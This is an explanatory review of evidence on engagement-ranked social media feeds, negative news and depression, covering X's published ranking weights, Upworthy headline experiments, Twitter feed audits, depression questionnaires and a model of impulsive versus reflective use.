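# Engagement-based recommendation, negative news and depression: what the evidence shows

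## How engagement ranking works and how mental health is measured

A recommender system is software that selects which items each user of a platform sees, and in what order. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X (Twitter until July 2023) and many news apps use one. Most of these systems rank items largely by predicted engagement, which is a model's estimate of how much a given user will click, like, reply, share and watch. Critics argue that such ranking favours distressing posts and bad news because people react to them, and that seeing them regularly makes some users depressed.

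That argument combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Ranking could push negative news up the feed without making anyone ill. Depressed people could also have gloomier feeds because they seek out gloomier posts. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what makes a platform's formula rank a post higher and what a depression score measures.

### From candidate posts to a feed

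X offers the clearest view of engagement ranking because it is the only major social network that has made parts of its recommendation code public (Engadget, 2026, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*).

When a user opens X, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to *x algorithm*, X's documentation of its code, some come from accounts the user follows, and a retrieval model picks others from accounts across the platform that the user doesn't follow. The pool contains a few thousand posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through whose author traced the August 2026 code with the help of AI.

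A second model then predicts what the user would do with each post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it estimates a separate probability for each action, such as liking the post, replying to it, sending it to a friend, muting its author or reporting it. The version that X released in January 2026 predicted fifteen actions, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X's engineers had by then removed "every single hand-engineered feature", so the model learned from users' histories instead. If angry posts draw replies, the model learns this from those histories, without anyone at X having to write a rule that favours such posts.

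The system combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. JOPR found that X keeps the top 50 posts and shows 35, with the other 15 available to replace any that a later safety check removes.

Each like or reply then enters the user's history, and the system uses recent behaviour to adjust the next batch of candidates. Platforms also run randomised tests of rival ranking methods to find the ones that keep users coming back. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole approach as a bet on revealed preferences, meaning that the platform takes engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. What users say they want to see, their stated preferences, may differ. A furious reply also counts as engagement, which is why *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees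 With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) could report on a study finding that X's feed "mistakes outrage for interest".

### The ranking formula

For a user *u* and a post *i*, the score is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here *a* stands for each action in turn, P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that user *u* takes action *a* on post *i*, and wₐ is the weight the company gives that action.

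An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. The model gives a calm post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. An angry post has a 6% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.56. The angry post ranks first, although the user is more likely to like the calm one and the formula has no term for anger. If both weights were 1, the posts would tie at 0.11, so the gap comes entirely from the decision to give replies more weight than likes.

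Negative weights can reverse the order again. If a "not interested" button has a weight of −40, and the model predicts a 1% chance that the user taps it on the angry post and no chance on the calm one, the angry post's score falls to 0.16, below the calm post's. Whether this kind of formula favours upsetting material therefore depends on its weights and on how users behave.

As JOPR explains, X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. It does not count the likes or reports the post has already received. People often misread the weights X published, −234 for reports and 0.5 for likes, as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. The weight for reports has to be large because reports are very rare, and with a small weight their tiny predicted probability would barely affect the score.

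### Which actions count on X now

Twitter first published ranking code in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted the high weight on negative feedback in that version and warned that platforms often change their weights. The August 2026 release again included the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cites the news site TechCrunch. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed the main ones: 20 for copying a post's link; 5 for replying to the post, quoting it or sending it in a private message; 4 for following the author; 1 for a repost; and 0.5 for a like.

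The numbers have since changed. The newest available figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, one user who reads each release with the Claude model. Mick compared a release from after 24 November 2026 with earlier ones.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying, when user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
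| Sending the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Reporting | −234 | −234 |

In the newest release, a mute has a weight of −58.8, a block −31.2 and a bookmark zero. Viewing time had little weight in August. JOPR gives 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of predicted viewing added as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

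In August, X weighted an ordinary reply ten times as heavily as a like, the same ratio as in the invented example. With X's August weights, the calm post would score 0.10 and the angry one 0.28. But "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, so the angry post would lose its lead if its predicted chance of getting that tap were about 0.42 percentage points higher than the calm post's. Small differences in how often users reject upsetting posts, and in how well the model predicts this, could determine whether X ranks those posts above calm ones.

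X then adjusts the sum in several ways. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It also discounts repeated posts by one author, to 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third, with a floor of 25%, which limits how far a busy news outlet can fill a feed. Mick found two newer pieces of code that deal more directly with provocation. One labels posts that fish for replies and removes their reply points, but it may not be running, because its last switch is outside the public code. The other, which X has left switched off, would take away 70% of the score of a stranger's post if its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes or if people clicked its link unusually often. X's name for this measure is "negativity".

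Less is documented about how other platforms rank content. Milli and colleagues cite a report from December 2021 that TikTok's model predicted watch time, likes and comments for each video. A formula based on watch time may favour different material from one based on replies and shares, so findings about X do not necessarily apply to other platforms.

### The chronological feed as a baseline

X's published code does not show which posts its algorithm promotes in practice. In January 2026 Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, argued in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new code was less transparent than it looked, because any bias is now inside the trained model, whereas earlier versions spelled out preferences in readable rules. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release was a "redacted"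 version of the algorithm. The August release addressed part of this criticism by adding the weights and, according to X, a ranker that outsiders can run. But a weight of 5 for replies does not show which posts the model expects users to reply to, so researchers have to look at real feeds to find out.

Researchers also need something to compare those feeds with, because a ranked feed may be full of bad news only because the user follows many news outlets. The usual comparison is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Amplification is the extra exposure that a type of content gets in the ranked feed compared with the chronological one. Milli and colleagues made this comparison in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest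 posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in mixed order, without knowing which feed each post came from.

This holds constant whom people follow. It does not show whether the ranking exploits users' weaknesses or gives them what they want, since users may prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they chose and have no button for saying so. Milli and colleagues therefore also asked participants, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it, and built a third feed from their answers.

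The newest-first baseline is imperfect because it favours whoever posts most often, and news outlets post a great deal. Earlier rankings have also influenced which accounts users follow, since X gives 4 points to posts that it expects to win their author a new follower. Where rankings have shaped the list of followed accounts, which researchers treat as the user's free choice, the comparison understates the recommender's effect over the years.

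### Mood, life satisfaction and depression

Studies of feeds and mental health measure quite different things, often under the single word "well-being".

Momentary mood is how someone feels right now. Researchers ask about it several times a day by phone, or straight after a person has seen something. Milli and colleagues, for example, asked how happy, angry, sad or anxious each post made the reader feel. Mood can change and recover within seconds. Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole, typically rated from 0 to 10, and it changes slowly. Clinical depression is a disorder that a clinician diagnoses. Under the standard American manual, a diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, together with real distress or trouble functioning. If a post makes a reader sad for a minute, it has changed their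 mood, but we can infer almost nothing about their life satisfaction or whether they have clinical depression.

Large studies cannot interview everyone, so they use questionnaires. The PHQ-8 asks how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had each of eight problems:

- little interest or pleasure in doing things
- feeling down or hopeless
- bad sleep
- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
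- feeling like a failure
- trouble concentrating
- being unusually slow or restless

Each of the eight answers on the PHQ-8 scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 24. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms, and researchers commonly treat 10 or more as probable depression. The longer PHQ-9 adds a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. The GAD-7 measures anxiety with seven questions scored the same way, for a total of 0 to 21, with thresholds at 5, 10 and 15.

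A person can score over the cut-off without having clinical depression. Suppose that 80 people in a group of 1,000 have clinical depression, and that a questionnaire correctly sorts 85% of those with it and 85% of those without it. It will flag 68 people who are depressed and 138 who are not, so only about a third of those flagged have the disorder. The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for signs of depression in people's posts. The PHQ-8 also covers a two-week period, so an experiment that changes a feed for an afternoon can affect mood but can hardly change a PHQ-8 score.

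### What an effect of 0.1 SD means

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. If PHQ-8 scores in a sample have an SD of 5 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is half a point on average. This would happen if half the people moved one answer by one step, for example from "several days" to "not at all".

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) in one person's score is tiny. A randomly chosen person from the affected group will have a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the unaffected group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Across a population, the same shift can matter more. If scores followed a bell curve and 10% of people scored above a cut-off, raising everyone's score by 0.1 SD would put nearly 12% above it. This is only a rough guide, because real symptom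 scores cluster near zero. An average shift of 0.1 SD could also come from a large effect on a few people and none on the rest.

An effect size is easier to judge when compared with something familiar. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered people's feeds for six months and reduced an index of hostility between supporters of rival American parties by 0.03 SD. As part of that change, the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change reversed about two and a half years of widening.

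The size of an SD also depends on which scores it is calculated from. Milli and colleagues report their effects in SDs of the ratings in the chronological feed. An effect of 0.2 SD on the sadness of posts describes a difference in the posts, so it can't be treated as equal in size to an effect of 0.2 SD on a depression questionnaire.

### Four explanations for one correlation

Suppose a survey finds that people with more bad news in their feeds have higher PHQ-8 depression scores. The ranking may have caused their symptoms by showing them distressing posts. If so, symptoms should fall when researchers give randomly chosen users a feed with fewer such posts.

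Low mood could also change what the feed shows. Someone who already feels low may linger on sad posts, which leads the recommender to show more of them. The feed would then reflect the person's mood, and making it calmer would not change their symptoms. If so, low mood should come before the change in the feed, and an automated test account that lingers on sad posts should start receiving more of them.

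Low mood can make a feed gloomier while a gloomier feed lowers mood, creating a feedback loop. In a simple linear model, let a drop of one unit in mood make the feed *a* units gloomier, and let each unit of gloom lower mood by *b*. An initial drop then grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − ab), as long as ab is below 1. The loop adds about 10% to the original drop if *a* and *b* are both 0.3, but multiplies it by more than five if both are 0.9. Showing that a loop exists therefore doesn't establish how much it matters, and an experiment that ends before the loop has gone round many times will miss part of its effect.

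A third factor may also cause both depression and heavier exposure to negative news. A person who loses a job may sleep badly, scroll for longer and read more about the economy, but would have become depressed even without the extra scrolling and reading. Wars and epidemics make the news more negative and lower people's mood at the same time. Selection may also contribute, because people who choose to follow a lot of grim news may have differed from other people before they used the app.

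Ranking is responsible only for the harm it adds beyond what a chronological feed would cause. Even solid proof that negative content causes depression would therefore not show that the recommender does. If the user would have seen the same posts in a chronological feed, the cause is the news or the user's choice of accounts.

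## Negative news: what readers click and what publishers post

A model that ranks by engagement will rank negative news higher only if users react to it more than to other news. Researchers can test whether they do by showing random groups of readers different headlines for the same story, which doesn't require a recommender. The best-known public collection of such tests comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 and famous for its clickbait.

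### The Upworthy headline tests

Upworthy's editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, and they tested the most promising ones. The site showed visitors different versions at random and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues started with 22,743 of these tests, from January 2013 to April 2015, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). The tests covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which visitors saw more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. The researchers dropped the many tests that varied only the picture and merged duplicate headlines, which left 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines, 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks.

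Each test compares headlines for the same story, so a difference in clicks must come from how the story is presented, not from some topics being more interesting than others.

The researchers measured negativity by counting words from LIWC, a standard dictionary with 744 negative words, such as "wrong" and "bad", and 620 positive ones, such as "love" and "pretty". A positive word that closely followed "not" or "no", as in "not happy", counted as negative. They divided each count by the length of the headline. This method is crude, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.30) with the ratings of eight human judges. But random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller. The researchers had also committed to their hypotheses and methods before they received the main data, which left little room for picking a convenient analysis afterwards.

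In an Upworthy headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, so its readers had not come for negative news.

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words linked to sadness, fear and anger would raise clicks and that words linked to joy would lower them. Sadness words did raise clicks slightly and joy words lowered them, but fear words also lowered clicks and anger words had no clear effect. The researchers stress that clicks do not measure how readers feel, so the tests cannot show whether the negative headlines made anyone feel worse.

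The main result has held up in two later checks. In 2023 a scientist noticed that some Upworthy tests had suspiciously unequal groups. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who had published the archive, traced the problem to the period from June 2013 to January 2014, when a caching fault probably showed everyone the same headline for a while and then switched to the next. The fault may have affected 22% of the archive's tests. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

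Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced both original findings and replaced the word counts with two large language models, which judged each headline's meaning. The advantage for negative headlines remained, but the penalty for positive ones disappeared. Positive wording, rather than a positive message, may therefore put readers off.

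### What a gain of 2.3% amounts to

The 2.3% is a relative gain. If 1.5% of the people who see a headline click on it, one more negative word raises the rate to about 1.53%, not to 3.8%. At that rate, someone who scrolls past 100 headlines a day would open about one extra story a month if every headline had one more negative word. Other features of a headline can matter far more. For one Upworthy story about cannabis, the click rates of four headlines ranged from 0.58% to 0.94%.

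A ranking can magnify a small advantage because it shows users only the top of the list. Suppose a system picks the 50 posts with the highest click rates from a pool of 2,500. Half the posts have one extra negative word, which raises their click rates by 2.3%, and the two halves are otherwise alike. If click rates follow a bell curve and vary little, with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, about three-quarters of the chosen posts will come from the negative half. If the standard deviation is 50% of the average, only about 53% will.

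Click rates for Upworthy's headlines varied even more than in the second case. The median was 1.07%, while the top 1% of headlines reached about 6% or more. A single negative word would therefore barely change what a feed selects from unrelated stories. The word matters more when an editor is choosing between two otherwise equally good headlines, and an editor who always picks the one with more clicks will drift towards negative wording over thousands of stories.

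The Upworthy tests compare gloomy and cheerful headlines for the same event. Feeds also respond to differences between events, which these tests cannot measure, such as how many more people would click on a story about a plane crash than on one about a new park.

### Outlets where negative headlines don't win

The Upworthy tests come from a single website and are more than ten years old. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint that draws on more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms, instead reports no average effect of negative language on engagement. Results differed sharply between platforms, and neither the platforms' content nor their structure explained why.

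The same preprint describes five experiments with 8,369 people, which suggest that the effect of negative language depends on readers' goals. People looking for credible information took negative language as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and they engaged less. Negative language could make a headline more appealing to people reading for enjoyment. Upworthy's readers, who mostly came for viral stories, were plausibly reading for enjoyment. If so, the 2.3% estimate would be sound for Upworthy but unreliable for a financial newspaper.

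A recommender may still be able to exploit negative news even if negativity has no effect on engagement on average. The average may combine gains on some platforms with losses on others. On a platform where the average effect is zero, a personalised model can still send negative stories to the people who open them.

Reactions also depend on whom the bad news is about, and the same story may feel threatening to one reader and satisfying to another. According to PsyPost's *How partisans change their news habits when the headlines look bad*, a study of browsing records found that American Democrats read more news when coverage was negative towards Republicans. Republicans read slightly more when it was negative towards their own party, mainly by turning to conservative outlets, and did not change their reading significantly when it was negative towards Democrats.

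### How much readers differ from one another

Laboratory studies have found that people in many countries tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good news. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, tested more than 1,100 people in 17 countries. Each person watched seven BBC World News stories in random order while wearing finger sensors that can detect tiny changes in sweating, a common measure of physiological arousal. On average, participants reacted more strongly to negative stories than to positive ones, but individuals varied considerably.

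The researchers chose what these participants watched, so the experiment measured reactions rather than choices. A person can react strongly to a story and still prefer to avoid similar ones. Kee, Gong and colleagues (2025) examined choice more directly in *Negatively Valenced and High-Arousal News Headlines Drive Preferential Evidence Accumulation*. In five studies, using methods that included brain imaging, they found that negative and arousing headlines influenced which stories people selected.

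The differences between people matter for recommenders if they last. A reader may lean towards bad news for years (a trait) or only during an election or a bad week (a state). *Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection* found signs of both in surveys in the United States, Canada and Sweden that asked people to choose among negative and positive headlines. Some of the differences between individuals persisted, with scores correlating across three years. Because the choices came from a questionnaire and not a personalised feed, a recommender cannot have produced that stability simply by serving each person more of the same.

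In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka (2025) looked for the same trait in everyday reading. They obtained six months of records for about 25,000 users of SmartNews, a news app that had roughly 50 million users worldwide in 2022. The records listed every story that appeared in a user's feed and whether the user opened it. Most click data omit the stories people passed over, so a researcher cannot tell whether a user prefers bad news or was shown little else.

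Such records can separate traits from states. Suppose that in March Anna opens 6% of the negative stories in her feed and 4% of the others, while Ben opens 4% of each. The difference between them looks like a trait if it stays about the same every month, and like a state if Anna's preference vanishes in April and Ben shows it in May. Across thousands of users, the researcher compares how much people differ from one another with how much each person changes from month to month.

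Noh and Soroka found that some users had a lasting tendency to choose more negative news than others. They also found that users with a stronger preference for negative news had more negative personalised feeds, which the app had based on their earlier choices.

Noh and Soroka explain that if the bias is mostly a trait, a feed may satisfy it but is unlikely to change it, whereas if the bias depends partly on circumstances, the feed's design could alter people's news habits over time. They expected the answer to be somewhere in between, and the lasting differences they found are compatible with that.

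Part of the stability in the SmartNews result could come from the app. A reader can open only what her feed contains, and a feed that has already adapted to her may keep prompting the same choices, perhaps by showing her the particular kinds of bad news that she can't resist. The questionnaire results make it unlikely that this explains all of the stability.

A feed can also match a preference without exaggerating it. If Anna would choose negative stories for 30% of her reading when left to herself, a feed with 30% negative stories matches her preference, while one with 50% exaggerates it. In both cases, her preference would appear to carry over into her feed. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare her feed with an unpersonalised one, as Milli and colleagues could in their Twitter audit.

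### Clicks, comments and shares

Fear and anger did not attract clicks on Upworthy, although earlier studies had linked them to sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this may be because clicking is private, while others can see a comment or a share. People may share a story to show which side they are on, and they share only a fraction of what they read.

*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* combined 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites with about 579 million posts on Facebook and Twitter. Users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles. The effect's size varied by site and platform, and in political news, users were more inclined to share negative articles about the opposing side.

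Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*. They collected 6.1 million Facebook posts published between January 2020 and April 2024 by 97 news organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain. They trained a language model to label each post as negative or not. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions, such as likes, and 13% fewer comments, with no significant overall difference in shares. The gap was concentrated in political news, where negative posts received about 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments.

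The first study follows articles from a news site to social media, where any reader can post a link. The second looks only at posts that outlets chose to put on their own Facebook pages, and an outlet may post only the bad news it expects to do well.

The Facebook result also depends on how one summarises the data. The median negative post about non-political matters received 107 reactions, against 59 for other non-political posts, but the mean was higher for the other posts because of a few hugely popular posts. Talaga and colleagues estimated the engagement of a typical post by a typical outlet on a typical day, so that the largest outlets and busiest periods would not dominate. This is reasonable, but someone who follows one large outlet that posts a lot of negative news may see a feed very different from the typical case.

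Neither study was an experiment, and Talaga and colleagues had no figures for how many people saw each post, which depended on Facebook's ranking. If Facebook showed negative posts to fewer people, those posts would have received fewer comments even if each viewer was just as likely to comment. The Upworthy tests avoid this problem because their measure is clicks per view.

Some older studies found that good news did better. Talaga and colleagues cite several, including a 2012 study by Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman of which *New York Times* articles readers emailed to others. Taken together, the studies support claims about particular kinds of readers, stories and actions, but not a general rule that people engage more with negative news. A formula that gives most weight to shares could therefore promote a negative political story that one based on likes would demote.

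### What publishers post, and why

A recommender can rank only what people post, and news outlets post a lot of bad news. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024) describes a study in which the psychologist Brian Knutson and colleagues analysed nearly 30 million tweets posted between 2011 and 2020 by more than 180 American news organisations from across the political spectrum. They scored each tweet's emotional tone with software that relies on word lists. The outlets posted almost twice as much negative content as positive, whereas individual users tend to post more positive content than negative.

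The software also separated calm from arousing language, so it could distinguish a gloomy report about slow growth from a furious one about a scandal. Negative, arousing posts like the second were the most likely to go viral. The most politically biased outlets, on the left and the right, posted roughly 12% more of them than balanced outlets did. Balanced outlets also posted more of them over the years, which Knutson interprets as copying the biased outlets to gain engagement. But the decade also brought more political conflict and ended with a pandemic, which would have made the news angrier and more frightening anyway.

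This finding can be consistent with the Facebook data, in which only about 12.6% of posts were negative, because Talaga and colleagues grouped neutral posts with positive ones. If 13% of an outlet's posts are negative, 7% positive and 80% neutral, it posts almost twice as much negative as positive content, but most of its posts are neutral. The studies also covered different platforms, years and countries, and used different methods to label posts. In the Facebook data, negative posts attracted only 10% to 13% of all engagement with the outlets' posts, so a user who follows mainstream outlets there won't necessarily have a mostly negative feed.

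Knutson points out that advertisers pay according to measures such as visits, likes and time on a page, so even a balanced outlet may gain from emotional posts. Outlets that get their readers through social media also depend on how the platform ranks their posts. According to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019), Upworthy's business collapsed after Facebook changed its feed in November 2013, and a year later the site had only 20 million unique visitors.

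The effects of ranking are harder to separate from the effects of the news itself because ranking can influence what publishers write. If editors learn that a platform rewards angry headlines, they may write more of them, and those headlines will also appear in chronological feeds and on the outlets' own websites. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* raises the possibility that even people who never use social media see more negative news for this reason. A comparison between a ranked and a chronological feed would miss this effect, because both would contain the angrier headlines.

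Publishers may also be misjudging their readers. In *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built a news app that let users change how an article was written, for example how complex or opinionated it was. In large field experiments, most users wanted less opinion and more fact, and this preference persisted over time. Those who could customise articles read news closer to their stated preferences and were more satisfied with it. Customising an article did not change the event it covered, so this is evidence about tone and not about the amount of bad news.

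Headlines may also interest people without conflict. Trattner (2026), in *Disse nyhetene klikker vi lettest på*, reports on a study that used AI to rewrite headlines. People found the rewritten headlines less polarising and were no less interested in the stories.

### Readers who turn away

Negative news also drives people away. Around 40% of people worldwide avoid the news, according to Jasemi (2026) in *Our brains aren't wired to handle this much bad news*, and researchers have repeatedly found that negativity is one of the main reasons. *The Paradox of Negative News*, a preprint, proposes that people are both drawn to negative headlines and put off by them, but at different times. They pay more attention to negative stories at first, and may start avoiding the news as they see more of them.

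If bad news drives some readers away, a headline test will overstate its appeal, because the test records clicks but not whether readers later delete the app. Avoidance also changes who remains in the data. Suppose that half of an app's users enjoy grim stories, the other half dislike them, and a third of the second half leave. The first half now makes up 60% of the audience, and the average click rate on grim stories rises although nobody's taste has changed. A model trained on the remaining users would therefore predict more clicks on such stories. The platform could detect the loss of users with randomised tests that run for several months, but a test of a few days would probably miss it.

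## What ranking adds to users' own choices

Even if negative posts attract more engagement, users may see them because of the accounts they follow rather than because of ranking. Suppose Maria follows ten accounts, and the two angriest have the most followers. Posts from those two will get the most likes and replies, but Maria would also see plenty of them in a chronological feed. A researcher who had only the posts and their like counts would find that angrier posts get more engagement, and might wrongly conclude that the algorithm had promoted them.

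Critics argued that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers towards extreme political channels. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues review, found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links on other websites, so many may have been looking for such videos.

Milli and colleagues tried to separate the effect of ranking from users' own choices by comparing each user's ranked and chronological tweets and asking the user which ones they wanted to see.

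### The 2023 Twitter audit

The participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. An overlay hid the page while the browser extension collected the ranked tweets, so participants didn't see them early. On average, only 2.35 of the ten ranked tweets also appeared among the ten chronological ones.

For each tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, sad and happy its author seemed, and how much of each emotion they felt themselves, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". People could take part up to four times, and the 806 participants gave 1,730 complete sets of ratings.

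The researchers averaged each participant's ratings of the ranked tweets and subtracted their average rating of the chronological ones. Because everyone rated both feeds, a participant who found everything sad did not distort the result. The table gives the average of these differences, expressed in standard deviations (SD).

| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
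| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Ranked tweets also made readers feel happier, by 0.12 SD. Milli and colleagues had predicted this, along with less anger, sadness and anxiety, reasoning that platforms keep the versions of a ranking that bring users back. But readers felt more anger, sadness and anxiety too.

Anger rose most, especially in political tweets, where the ranking raised expressed anger by 0.75 SD and felt anger by 0.37 SD. Sadness, the emotion closest to depression, rose least. These SDs are for participants' average ratings, which vary less than ratings of single tweets, so a shift of 0.09 SD is even smaller relative to the normal variation from tweet to tweet.

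Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but they valued the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. So for politics at least, ranking showed people tweets they were less inclined to want, even though Twitter's own tests had found that it made users spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues built the third feed from people's answers about what they wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, but it contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by engagement ranking, so a platform that applied stated preferences to all its posts might produce a quite different feed.

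The audit measured how people felt about one tweet at a time, in a survey that took about half an hour. It did not measure their mood at the end of a session or after a month. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Reader bias probably doesn't explain the findings about the tweets themselves, because the researchers got similar results when they put the same questions to GPT-4.

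### Audits since 2023

A separate 2023 audit by Bouchaud and colleagues, cited in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), also found that X's ranked timeline favoured emotionally charged and toxic posts.

The largest of the newer audits used software instead of human participants. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 test accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the American presidential election, to 28 November. GPT-4o operated each account as one of 14 invented people, whose ages, home towns and political views came from census and survey data. It could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. Each account was meant to spend four sessions a day on the ranked feed and four on the chronological one.

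Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and were 39% more common in the ranked one (margin of error 14% to 70%). Polarising posts, which set one social group against another, made up 14.0% of the chronological feed and were 32% more common in the ranked one. In a feed of 100 posts, ranking added about one or two toxic posts and four or five polarising ones. Accounts simulating left-leaning users got 80% more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while those simulating right-leaning users got no significant increase.

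These accounts were new, so X had little history to work from. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a reanalysis of Milli and colleagues' data, mentions a common criticism of automated audits that applies here: a ranking may simply reflect preferences learned from users as a whole. Morosini and colleagues also point out that the ranked feed includes posts from strangers. Their figures therefore cover everything that changes when a user switches feeds, not only the order of posts. The accounts to follow were also selected from X's own suggestions, so X had already influenced the chronological feed used as the baseline.

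Toxicity is also different from bad news, since an insult can be toxic without containing any news. The ranked feed may even contain less news. In an experiment on X that Nature Asia summarises, the algorithm demoted posts from traditional news outlets and showed more from political activists. Because news outlets post so much negative material, a ranked feed could contain angrier posts than a chronological one and still carry fewer reports of disasters.

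The ranking system that X released in January 2026 may well favour angry posts too, but audits from 2023 and 2024 predate it, so they can't show by how much.

### Impulse and reflection

To explain why people engage with posts that they say they don't want, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host, who wants the guest to be happy, refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

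Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's wishes as what the user really wants. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective side, as long as it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one post takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective side is still interested.
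- *p* is the chance that a post grips the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

Once the reflective side has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the user stays until a post fails to grip. On average, this gives:

posts seen per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part before the middle operator covers the posts the user wanted, and the part after it covers the posts seen after that. The user's reflective side can foresee all this, and if the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app.

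Invented numbers show why this is awkward for a platform. Let *v* be 1.5 and *W* be 1.

| Change to the feed | q | p | Posts seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Posts stay interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Posts are more gripping | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Posts are more gripping still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that records only how many posts people view can't distinguish the second feed from the third, even though one has made the user better off and the other has made her much worse off. If the platform keeps making posts more gripping, her visits lengthen to 15 posts, at which point she gains nothing from them. If it then takes one more step, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

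In this model, gripping posts can benefit users if they are also more valuable. Suppose that *v* rises by 0.4 × *p*. The net benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9. Up to *p* = 0.5, a platform that pursued engagement would also make its users better off.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it misreads their behaviour, so a bad feed isn't necessarily the result of greed. But the model doesn't show how common such feeds are, and it has no term for sadness or anger. Researchers would have to measure whether people read war reports on impulse or because they value them.

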